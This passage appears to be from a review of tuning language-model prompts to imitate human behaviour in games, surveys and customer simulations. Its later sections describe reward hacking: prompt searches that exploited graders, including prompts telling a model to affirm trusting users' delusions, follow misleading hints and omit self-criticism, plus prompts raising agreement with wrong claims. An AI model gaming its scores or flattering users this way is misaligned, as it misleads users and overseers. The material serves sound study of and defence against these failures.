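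The researchers also invented four new games, three using numbers from 1 to 10 and one using numbers from 1 to 7. They recruited 1,000 people online, and the 955 who passed a validation check each played one of the games. The reasoning mixture, still with its original weights, had a KL divergence 53% to 73% lower than the untuned model's. In two of the four games it also passed a much harder test, predicting the new players better than Arad and Rubinstein's human data did. A tuned simulator can therefore be more useful than human data from a slightly different setting.

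### A test on 1,500 games

Four new games are too few to show how often the mixture fails, so the researchers defined a family of games by varying the lowest and highest numbers, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it and other details. In one game, each player chooses a number from 7 to 22 and receives that many points plus one. Both players get 2 more points if their numbers differ by more than 4. The family has 883,320 games, including some that reward cooperation and others that are purely competitive.

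The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three for each game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The researchers had built the tuned agents months earlier, and they registered their plan and all the agents' responses before anyone played.

The main measure is how much probability each model gave to the choices people made. On average, the tuned agents gave those choices 1.54 times as much probability as the untuned model did, for example about 15% instead of 10%.

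| Compared with | Probability ratio | Games where the tuned agents predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 1.54 | 71.5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 64.0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62.2% |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 | 64.3% |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The cognitive hierarchy model is an established theory in which people reason to different depths. The researchers added the comparison with this model after registering their plan, in response to suggestions.

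A uniform guess, shown in the last row of the table, did better than the untuned model, the Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model, so beating those three is a weak test. The tuned model also beat the uniform guess, but only modestly. With ten options, its advantage amounts to giving people's choices a probability of about 12% instead of 10%.

The measure also penalises confident mistakes. When the researchers checked only whether each model's most probable option matched people's choice, the Nash equilibrium was right 30.4% of the time and the cognitive hierarchy model 28.5%, compared with 24.3% for the tuned agents and 16.8% for the untuned model. The tuned agents were better at spreading probability sensibly across the options than at picking the most likely one.

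The size of the advantage also depends on how much random play is mixed into the predictions. An equilibrium often gives some options zero probability, so its score would be infinitely bad if even one person chose one of them. To avoid this, the researchers mixed 20% random play into every prediction except the cognitive hierarchy model's. With 5% random play, the ratio against the Nash equilibrium rises from 1.38 to about 2.5, and with 30% it falls to about 1.2. The tuned agents stay ahead in every version, but reporting a single ratio would overstate how precisely their advantage is known.

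### What random sampling guarantees

The researchers had human data for only a small fraction of the 883,320 games, but they can estimate how well the agents would do across all of them, just as pollsters estimate the views of all voters from a sample. If the sampled games are drawn at random from a family fixed in advance, the average advantage in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average advantage in the family.

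For each game, let the advantage be the average difference between the log probabilities that the tuned and untuned models gave to people's choices. With n games and m people per game,

standard error of the average advantage = √((B + W/m) / n)

B is the variance of the true advantage between games, and W is the variance between people within a game. In the study, the average advantage over the untuned model was 0.43, which corresponds to a ratio of e^0.43, or 1.54. The standard error of the advantage was 0.018, so the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.48 to 1.59.

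For the same total number of people, the formula gives a smaller standard error when there are many settings with a few people in each. Suppose the shop can compare its simulator with at most 300 real customers, and B is 0.2 and W is 1. The standard error is 0.07 with 100 kinds of request and three customers for each. It rises to 0.15 with ten kinds and 30 customers for each, because the extra customers provide no information about the kinds of request that the shop left out.

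Fixing the family of games in advance prevents researchers from using the results to pick games on which their agents did well. It also makes clear what the guarantee covers. The interval doesn't apply to a three-player game or a second round of play, however similar the game may seem, because both are outside the family. It also doesn't apply to people from a very different population or to another version of GPT-4o.

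Even within the family, the guarantee covers only average performance. The untuned model predicted better in more than a quarter of the sampled games, although some of those results are noise from having only three players. A shop about to launch one new product needs to know how well the simulator will do on that product, and an average over many products is only a rough guide.

A smaller study in the same paper shows that the gains can shrink in settings further from the tuning data. The researchers used a prompt template with numbers for self-interest, efficiency and dislike of inequality, and tuned those numbers on six games in which one person divides money between two people. The average gap between the percentages of simulated and human players choosing an option fell from 42 percentage points to 20. In 20 two-stage games, it fell from 52 to 17 points for the first player and from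 29 to 15 for the second. In eight new three-player games with 494 participants, it fell only from 25.9 to 20.6 points, and the tuned agents did at least as well as the untuned ones in five of the eight.

### Whether the prompts need a theory

The failed prompts in these experiments were weak comparisons, since nobody would expect Julius Caesar's name or an instruction to pick 17 to predict play in a new game. Their failure shows that a good fit to one game is little evidence of a good fit to others, but it doesn't establish that prompts must be based on a theory.

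Tuning on several different settings might be enough to make the match hold in new ones. A prompt such as "Always pick 17" can fit one game, but no fixed number fits several games in which people choose differently. In the division games, the researchers tried a deliberately silly template with numbers for enjoying the sitcom *New Girl*, a passion for taxidermy and swimming ability. On the six training games, no combination of values matched people more closely than the untuned model did, so the training data alone was enough to reject the template.

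The researchers didn't test their method against prompts that an optimiser model writes freely and a program scores on several games at once. They expect such a search to keep finding prompts that fit the training games but fail elsewhere, because so many different instructions produce the same behaviour. That is plausible, especially with only one training game.

The theory also can't explain everything the tuned agents got right. If each person always reasoned to the same level, the theory would predict the same choices in the costless variant as in the original game, since 19 still beats 20 and 18 still beats 19. But people changed their choices, and the tuned agents changed theirs in much the same way. This shift probably came from what GPT-4o had learned about how people respond to payoffs, while the prompts provided a range of reasoning levels. The tuned agents also wrote out their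 reasoning before choosing, which may explain some of their advantage over an untuned model that received only the rules.

Evidence from outside language models suggests that theory helps when a model is applied to new groups of people. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted models of how much people value a gamble to data from some groups of participants and tested them on others. Machine-learning methods predicted slightly better than economic theories within most groups, but their worst errors across groups were much larger than those of the theories. The researchers divided each error by the lowest achievable error, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for a standard theory of risk and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a common machine-learning method.

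When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had faced the same gambles, the difference almost disappeared. The theory's advantage came from predicting choices better when the gambles were new, rather than when the people were. By analogy, a theory-based prompt should help the shop most with new kinds of request, and less when different customers bring the same requests. But Andrews and colleagues studied formulas with a few fitted numbers, and a language model can interpret a written theory in ways that a formula can't.

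The shop doesn't have a theory of customer behaviour as precise as levels of reasoning, but it could still tune its prompts on returns and lost parcels together, then test the best one on refunds. An instruction such as "you worry about being blamed for the problem" might also work for refunds, but "mention the tracking number twice" wouldn't. If the prompt fails on refunds and the shop revises it, the shop needs to test the new version on another kind of request.

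### Other models and longer games

Every simulation in *General Social Agents* used GPT-4o, now an old model. Tuned prompts can lose their gains on another model, as the toxic-comment prompts did. A mixture is especially vulnerable to this because its weights compensate for how one model responds. If a newer model reasons more deeply when told to vary between levels 1 and 3, the same weights will produce different choices.

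Untuned models differ greatly even on the original 11–20 game. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran it 1,000 times on each of eight models. Most models chose 19 or 20, but GPT-3.5 spread its choices more widely than people do. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced of the eight, didn't change their choices in the game's two variants. Telling a model to act as a human or a rational player, or translating the rules into Chinese, also changed the results for some models.

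Gao and colleagues also tried worked examples, reasoning instructions and fine-tuning. Only a fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced the human distribution, and they think it had merely learned the published results. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments, also failed to reproduce the distribution. The reasoning mixture's fit is impressive by comparison, because it came from ten short prompts and carried over to games that the tuning hadn't used.

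Newer models don't reliably behave more like people by default. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared twelve models on 30 tests, and their average scores ranged only from 50.4 to 63.6. Smaller models often beat larger ones, and GPT-5 scored 59.1 with more reasoning and 60.0 with less. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies of strategic games, all of which report at least one measurable difference between models and people. In one study of a bargaining game, models with better reasoning played closer to the theoretical solution and less like people.

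Greater capability can also help, because a tuned prompt works only if the model can follow it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models formulas for how a court changes its mind as it hears evidence, including common biases such as clinging to an initial opinion. Large models could follow the formulas approximately, while small ones often couldn't without further training. The study didn't test whether the formulas match real jurors. Still, it suggests that a stronger model could play less like a person by default but more like one when a good prompt describes how people play.

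All the human choices in the 1,500-game test were first moves. In many settings people learn as they go, so a match at the start may not last. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, simulated a ten-round game in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. People typically start by contributing about half of their money and then give less and less. The simulated players' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the size of the model. Raising the temperature made their choices more varied but didn't make them learn. Teo's paper is a working draft that covers only one older family of models, Qwen 2.5, and its prompts weren't tuned to human data. Real customers also change, losing patience over several turns, so a simulated customer that matches their first messages may not match their tenth.

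There seems to be no published replication of the 1,500-game result. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on simulated societies, cites it as evidence that theory-based instructions generalise, but doesn't repeat the test. A replication with two or three current models would take little work, since the human choices already exist. It would need to test each model with both the old weights and refitted ones, to tell whether a failure came from the theory or the weights.

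### Correcting simulations with new human data

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) question the practice of showing that a simulation matches people in one setting and then trusting it in a related one. A match in the first setting can't rule out a systematic error in the second. They cite a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human result wasn't significant, depending on the model. Checking only the established effects would have made the simulations look much more reliable than they were.

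For research that has to support firm conclusions, Hullman and colleagues recommend collecting some human data in the new setting and using it to correct the simulation. A simple version is

corrected average = simulated average + (human average − simulated average on the same cases)

Suppose the shop starts selling furniture, and 2,000 simulated furniture customers complain in 8% of chats. The shop also takes a random sample of 100 real furniture chats and simulates each one, giving the simulated customer the same goal as the real one. If 12 of the real customers complain and 9 of the simulated ones do, the corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, provided the sample is random.

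But a poor simulator makes the correction noisy. With the best weighting of the simulated data and unlimited simulations, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real individuals. At the correlation of .20 found for digital twins, the reduction is 4%, about as useful as adding four real customers to every hundred. A simulator tuned only to match a population may therefore save very little human data.

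### New survey questions and new populations

Surveys allow a larger test of generalisation because they cover many questions and many groups. Researchers can withhold some of the questions or groups from a model and measure how well it predicts the missing answers.

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys on health, politics and values. They scored agreement using transport distance, with 100 for a perfect match. For the strongest model in each of five families, telling the model whom to imitate, such as a woman or a person of a certain age, made little difference. When these models gave one answer at a time, the average score was 64.0 with or without this information. When they instead stated the percentage of people who would choose each answer, the averages rose to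 80.1 without the demographic information and 81.1 with it.

The researchers then trained a simple regression to predict human percentages from the models' percentages, and tested it on questions that weren't used to train it. This calibration raised the scores in about 95% of the comparisons, by 16.3 points on average. One to ten questions with known human answers could be enough to train it. Agreement improved for some demographic groups and got worse for others.

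Some of that gain may not come from the models. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 calibrated scores without demographic information, spread across four different models, were exactly 80.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave no weight to the model's answers and predicted about the same share for every option. An even split is a surprisingly good guess for many opinion questions, as it was for the 1,500 games. A study of calibration therefore needs to report how well that guess scores on its own.

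In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) tested new questions and new populations separately. They compared plain questions, prompts designed to convey a respondent's personality, and two kinds of fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the answer percentages in the training data. Their own method added a second stage that trained it on how answers shift when one background trait changes, such as living in a town instead of the countryside. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers for the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

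| Method | New questions | New populations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | .342 | .317 | .281 |
| Designed prompt | .368 | .307 | .292 |
| Standard fine-tuning | .200 | .179 | .185 |
| Fine-tuning with shifts | .183 | .169 | .180 |

The designed prompts did no better overall than the plain questions, while both kinds of fine-tuning cut the divergence by more than a third. The gain from fine-tuning held even when both the questions and the people were new. This is good evidence that training on human answers can teach a model something general about how people respond to surveys.

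It's weaker evidence against prompt tuning, because nobody had searched for the prompts or scored them against human answers. Kambhatla and colleagues didn't tune their demographic prompts either. A fair test would give a prompt search the same training questions as the fine-tuned model and compare both on the hidden questions. Until someone runs that test, these results are mainly a reason not to assume that a careful description of a person will produce that person's opinions.

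Huang and colleagues also tested a baseline that simulation studies often leave out: taking a small human sample for the question they wanted to predict and reporting its percentages. This gave an average divergence of .012, compared with at least .207 for the designed prompts on the same task. Their fine-tuning method did slightly better than the sample, with a divergence between .008 and .009. If the shop already has a few hundred furniture chats, it should first check whether it can answer its question by counting complaints in those chats. It needs the simulator for things that old chats can't provide, such as customers' reactions to an assistant that doesn't exist yet.

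### When the model or the people change

The setting can also change when a company updates the model. Gao and colleagues point out that companies may do this without changing the model's version name. The same prompt then produces different output probabilities, and the simulator may match the human data less closely.

Using a dated version of the model, where the company offers one, reduces this risk until the company withdraws that version. The shop can also repeat a fixed set of simulated conversations every month, with the same prompts and the same version of its assistant. If each run gives as much information as 1,000 independent turns, and the simulated customers ask questions in 12% of turns, two runs should differ by less than 3 percentage points about 95% of the time if the model hasn't changed. A larger gap is a reason to repeat the check, and a second large gap suggests that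 the model has changed. The check should also cover behaviours that the score doesn't measure, since an update could make the simulated customers more patient without changing how often they ask questions.

Human data can also go out of date or fail to fit a new population, even when the game is nearly the same. *General Social Agents* reports that the most common choice in its 1–10 version of the game was 8, which corresponds to 18 in the original. Arad and Rubinstein's students had most often chosen 17. The new players were online workers instead of students, and they were playing for points instead of shekels, so the difference doesn't show that people in general had changed since 2012.

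The monthly check can't detect this because it compares the simulator only with its own past behaviour, so the shop also needs recent human chats. If customers have learned that short commands work best with its assistant, new chats will contain fewer pleasantries than the human reference data, and a simulator that still matches that data perfectly will be wrong. With a prompt mixture, the shop can often update the simulator by refitting each prompt's share to the new chats. If the model has changed, the shop has to run every prompt again first. The ten reasoning prompts in the 11–20 game took 100 runs each, or 1,000 in total, far fewer than a new search would need.

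## When the prompt exploits the score

Suppose the shop's search settles on the instruction "In about one message in eight, ask the agent what they mean." The simulated customers now ask a clarifying question in 12% of their turns, just like real ones. A rerun also gives 12%, so the match isn't luck, and the rate is the same for refunds and lost parcels. But the questions come at random, whether or not the assistant was confusing. The shop wanted customers who get confused where real ones do, and the score measures only how often they ask.

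AI researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without an intention to cheat, because a search keeps whichever prompts score well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts even neglect as a form of it, since nothing in the search protects qualities that the score leaves out.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a case from a defect-detection system in commercial use. A judge model checked the reasons the system gave, and a revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had copied vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the system was no more precise at finding defects.

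### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

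Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score. This can be noise, as in the winner's curse, or a stable trait. For example, both confused and chatty customers ask questions, so a search that needs to raise the question rate may do so partly by making customers chattier. Rerunning the prompt won't reveal this because the extra chattiness will persist across runs.

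In the extremal variant, a relationship breaks down outside the range in which it was observed. Ordinary prompts that produce shorter messages look more human, because untuned simulators write far too much. A score that rewarded brevity would favour prompts that make simulated customers answer everything with "ok", even though human messages average nine words. Scoring the distance from the human average length removes this incentive, but using a classifier can bring it back.

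The causal variant comes from changing a measure without changing what normally produces it. Real customers make typos because they type fast on small keyboards, mostly in hurried messages. The instruction "put a typo in one message in five" can match the human rate exactly, but the typos may appear where no human makes them, such as in an order number that a customer would have pasted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with answer length. If good answers are long only because they are informative, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

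The adversarial variant involves someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An optimiser model instructed to raise a score is in a similar position to the breeders. If it learns that the program counts question marks, it can write "end some of your requests with a question mark". The search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* supplies feature values, which make such shortcuts easier to find.

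A flawed score doesn't always do harm. In an example from Wahi, a judge gives every candidate ten points too many, and the ranking is still correct. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Roughly speaking, a long search wastes effort if the score is always slightly wrong, but is more dangerous if the score is usually right and occasionally very wrong, because the search tends to find those large errors.

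### Classifiers trained against one simulator

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* trains its classifier only on real customers and the standard simulator, so the classifier's output for any other kind of customer is largely arbitrary. Suppose real customers write 2 to 25 words per message and the standard simulator writes 35 to 80. A classifier that uses only length might put the boundary at 30 words, and it would classify a customer who types a single letter per message as real.

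The type of classifier makes this worse. The researchers used a random forest, which combines many sequences of yes-or-no tests such as "fewer than 30 words?" Once a value passes the last threshold, increasing it further doesn't change the output, so an absurd value gets the same probability as the most extreme human one. A fixed classifier can therefore give simulated users scores as high as those of real users even when they behave quite differently, as happened on WildChat.

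A score can even penalise a quality that people would consider human. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) used transcripts from Turing tests, in which a judge chats with a person and an AI system and guesses which is which. A model rated the transcripts on 16 traits from 1 to 5, and the researchers fitted the weights that best separated the people from the AI systems. Brief, casual replies got a weight of 1.37 and small typos 0.71, but natural, idiomatic phrasing got −0.73.

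These weights detect AI systems fairly well. On separate conversations about cancer, people scored 3.0 points higher than AI systems on average. But when the score is used as a tuning target, a model gains 2.9 points if its rating for natural phrasing falls from 5 to 1, which is nearly the whole difference between the two groups. Hasan and colleagues point out that the weights are not a universal measure of human-likeness.

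The researchers later trained models' weights on this score, and people more often judged the resulting models human-like despite the score's odd incentive. In the model they examined most closely, the largest change was in brief, casual replies, the trait weighted most heavily in the score. Conversations also varied less on several traits, including follow-up questions and staying on topic.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* calls the risk "adversarial drift" and relies on the coverage score to limit it. Simulated customers who type single letters produce conversations far from any real one, so their coverage is poor. Suppose they score 0.99 with the classifier and 0 for coverage, while more realistic customers score 0.75 and 0.6. With equal weights, the realistic customers win by 0.675 to 0.495. With 80% of the weight on the classifier, the single-letter customers win by 0.792 to 0.72. The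 paper's search gives coverage less weight at first, so this protection is weakest then.

Another remedy is to add the tuned simulator's conversations to the training data and retrain the classifier, which would then easily identify single-letter customers. But each retraining changes the score, so the shop has to rescore its earlier prompts before comparing them with new ones.

Refitting the classifier also shows which differences remain. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared real social media replies with replies from nine open models. On Twitter, the number of hashtags and emojis at first distinguished the models' replies from the real ones. The researchers then improved the set-up, mainly by adding examples of each user's writing and related earlier posts to the prompt. When they refitted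 the classifier, average word length had become the most useful feature on all three platforms studied.

Neither remedy can detect a difference that the features leave out. If the only feature for typos is their rate, a simulated customer who makes typos in unrealistic places has the same feature vector as a real one. The coverage score treats the two as identical, and retraining can't separate them. A classifier that uses the full text could detect the difference, but such classifiers often identify nearly every conversation from the simulator as fake, so their scores give the search little information about which prompts are better.

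### An experiment with flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately ran GEPA with scores that it could exploit. The target model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three stronger models each served as the optimiser model. For each of three tasks, the researchers also defined a true reward, which measured what a sensible developer would want. Neither GEPA nor the optimiser model had access to the true reward.

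The first task consisted of multiple-choice questions. Half had a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside one option or a line of code that appeared to check the answer. The score rewarded the hinted answer when there was a hint and the correct answer otherwise.

In the second task, a simulated user asked whether a delusional idea was true. Summaries of earlier chats showed whether this user followed AI advice blindly or checked it. The score rewarded agreeing with trusting users and replying sensibly to sceptical ones.

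The third task was to link two words through a chain of common phrases, then list every reason the links might be invalid. A judge model read the whole reply, including the self-criticism, so listing a flaw could lower the score.

Tuning generally raised the score and the exploitation rate, and lowered the true reward. The table gives the results for the highest-scoring prompts. The exploitation rate is the share of exploitable test cases in which the target model used the exploit.

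| Task | Score | True reward | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with hints (six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the strategy openly. One sorted users into "The Believer" and "The Skeptic", and instructed the model to open its replies to believers with "Absolutely" or something similar and never to debunk their ideas. The best prompt for word chains instructed the model to declare every link valid and never to doubt its own answer. The researchers also trained the target model's weights on the same scores. The trained models exploited the scores too, but their written reasoning included the strategy less consistently.

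However, in three of the four versions of the search, the researchers told the optimiser model to look for exploits and assured it that the environment was simulated and nobody would be harmed. They added this request because the optimiser models seemed reluctant to suggest exploits without it. Every prompt in the table came from one of these three versions.

On the questions with hints, the searches still found and described the exploit without the request. In each of the other two tasks, only one search without the request reached an exploitation rate above 60%. For word chains, the prompts from that search described the exploit in 32% of the cases where it occurred, compared with 93% for equally exploitative prompts from searches with the request and 1% for the reasoning of the trained models. The 32% figure is the closest to the shop's situation, since the shop wouldn't ask for exploits,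 but it comes from a single search.

The shop also can't count on an optimiser model to avoid the instruction "use lowercase and add typos", which looks like a sensible way to imitate customers and isn't obviously wrong in the way that encouraging a delusion is.

### Editing the exploit out

Biddulph and Carroll then had Gemini 3 Pro delete the instructions that caused the exploitation. The score fell, but the true reward rose and exploitation became less common. In one prompt about delusional ideas, the edit removed the whole strategy for responding to trusting users. The instructions for sceptical users then applied to everyone: be kind, explain that there is no evidence and suggest professional help.

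Gemini had an advantage because the researchers had told it exactly which exploit to remove. They repeated the experiment, giving it only a general definition of exploiting a score. The results were very similar for two of the tasks. In word chains, however, naming the exploit cut its rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. With the general definition, the rate was 43% and the true reward was 0.41.

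Gemini didn't identify "Do NOT include critique" as an exploit because it had no information showing that every user had asked for a critique. Whoever edits a tuned prompt therefore needs to know what the users want. For the shop, the editor needs to be someone who has handled real complaints.

### How far a readable prompt protects

A readable prompt can have effects that its text doesn't state. Wahi notes that one line can change a model's behaviour considerably while a long addition can change it little, so limiting the length of edits doesn't limit their effects. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiment, one prompt described the target model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". The model then copied the answer in the script more often, although this line didn't tell it to. Another prompt recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the model to support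 delusions with pseudoscience.

Two instructions can also combine badly. An early prompt for word chains required the model to avoid weak links and to give every chain three words. When the model couldn't do both, it typically used a weak link without mentioning it. Such cases were rare, and most appeared after the editing model had removed the main instruction but left traces of it. The researchers think a careful reader would usually notice them.

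Subtler effects may be harder to notice in a user simulator. For example, the prompt "You are a retired teacher" could make the simulated customer more formal, more patient and worse with websites than real retired teachers are, even though the prompt mentions none of these stereotypes.

Faults that the target model already had also don't appear in the prompt. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model hardly criticised itself whatever its instructions were, so the tuned prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism. Simulated customers are too cooperative even before tuning, and a search that doesn't measure cooperation can leave that fault in place without adding anything about it to the prompt.

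Searches that choose individual tokens, like AutoPrompt, can produce unreadable prompts because nothing requires the result to make sense. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) cites the example "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". Several models are more likely to explain how stars form after this prompt than after a normal question.

Even these prompts are partly interpretable. Rakotonirina and colleagues studied 208 of them, each ten tokens long, for a model with 6.9 billion weights. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the output, and the last token usually led naturally into the model's reply. Researchers who saw a prompt together with its output could tell fairly well which tokens mattered. However, the models were small and older, and someone who read only the prompt would have found this harder. A shop that wants to review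 its prompts would therefore do better with a search in which a language model writes them in ordinary sentences.

### Behaviour that nobody measured

Matching some features perfectly leaves the others free to change, and a few studies have measured what happens to them. When Pagan and colleagues improved their set-up, the classifier had more trouble telling models from people, but the models' replies moved further in meaning from what the real users had written. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on Twitter.

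They also generated 20 replies to each message, then selected the one a classifier rated most human and the one closest in meaning to the real reply. The two methods chose the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance. On Reddit, the median similarity to the real reply was 0.19 when the classifier's rating decided the choice and 0.36 when meaning did.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second method used the real reply to make its choice. Lower similarity is also not always a fault, since a reply can be human without resembling what a particular user wrote. Not every unmeasured quality suffered, as the models' replies differed from human ones on far fewer topics and emotions after the improvements.

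Giving the model the content seems to avoid the conflict. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), the prompt included a summary of what the text should cover. Adding five examples of an author's writing improved the style match and slightly increased similarity in meaning. User simulators usually receive a goal and the relevant facts, so the shop's situation is closer to this one. The shop should still check that its simulated customers state their order numbers and requests correctly after tuning.

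Whether a model should copy human faults depends on what it is for. A simulated customer should misread instructions about as often as real customers do. But a shop that tunes its assistant to sound like its human staff doesn't want the assistant to copy their mistakes.

A prompt can match the human agreement rate by making the assistant agree with more wrong claims. Suppose customers' claims are right 80% of the time, and staff agree with 90% of the right claims and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall agreement rate of 80%. The untuned assistant agrees with 95% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones, for an overall rate of 78%. A prompt that raises only the second figure, to 20%, brings the assistant's overall rate to exactly 80% but doubles the number of wrong claims it endorses.

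Matching human data can also make a model dishonest. People mention their commutes and their children, and a model that copies this has to make up its own. This is harmless when the model is simulating a customer, but an assistant that does it is lying to a real one.

Hasan and colleagues report that training for human-likeness largely preserved their models' performance on other benchmarks. This is reassuring about general ability, but the training changed the models' weights rather than a prompt. None of the studies described here measured whether tuning a prompt to human data makes an assistant less honest or more willing to agree with errors. The shop would have to test that itself, for instance by having customers make claims the shop knows are false.

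### Checks against exploitation

The most direct check is to compare unscored features with human data, as for side effects. The best features for finding an exploit are those that depend on why the behaviour occurs. If simulated customers ask questions because they are confused, they should ask more often after a confusing answer than after a clear one. If they make typos because they are in a hurry, the typos should cluster in short, fast replies. A prompt that exploits the score will usually fail these tests. If the shop adds a feature to the score after the prompt fails on it, later tuning will target that feature, so the shop needs a new one for the next check.

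A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. It should come from another model family, answer a different question, and play no part in choosing the prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, warn that a judge's agreement with people can decline when the conversations change, even if the judge stays the same. A prompt search changes the conversations on purpose, so agreement on untuned conversations is weak evidence of agreement on tuned ones. The shop should also have people rate a sample of the tuned conversations and check whether the judge still agrees with them. A more capable judge won't fully solve the problem, because biases such as a preference for fluent text persist in stronger models.

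Blind readers may notice an exploit such as a typo in a pasted order number, but they also miss a lot. In the Turing tests that Hasan and colleagues analysed, judges who had chatted with both a person and an AI system identified the person only 54.6% of the time. A simple formula based on a model's ratings classified about 77% of the same dialogues correctly. Readers may do better with 20 conversations from one prompt than with one, because repetition across customers often reveals an exploit.

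The last check is to read the prompt and ask why a real customer would do what each line requires. A line that gives no reason, such as "write fewer than ten words", may exploit the score. Long prompts are harder to review, but Biddulph and Carroll cut theirs to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the shorter versions still described the exploits.

The shop can also delete a suspicious line and run the simulation again. Suppose it removes "In about one message in eight, ask the agent what they mean", and the question rate falls from 12% to 5%. If the remaining questions mostly follow confusing answers, the deleted line was making simulated customers ask questions when they weren't confused. The new prompt scores lower, but it is a better starting point for finding an instruction that makes simulated customers misunderstand the same things real customers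 do.
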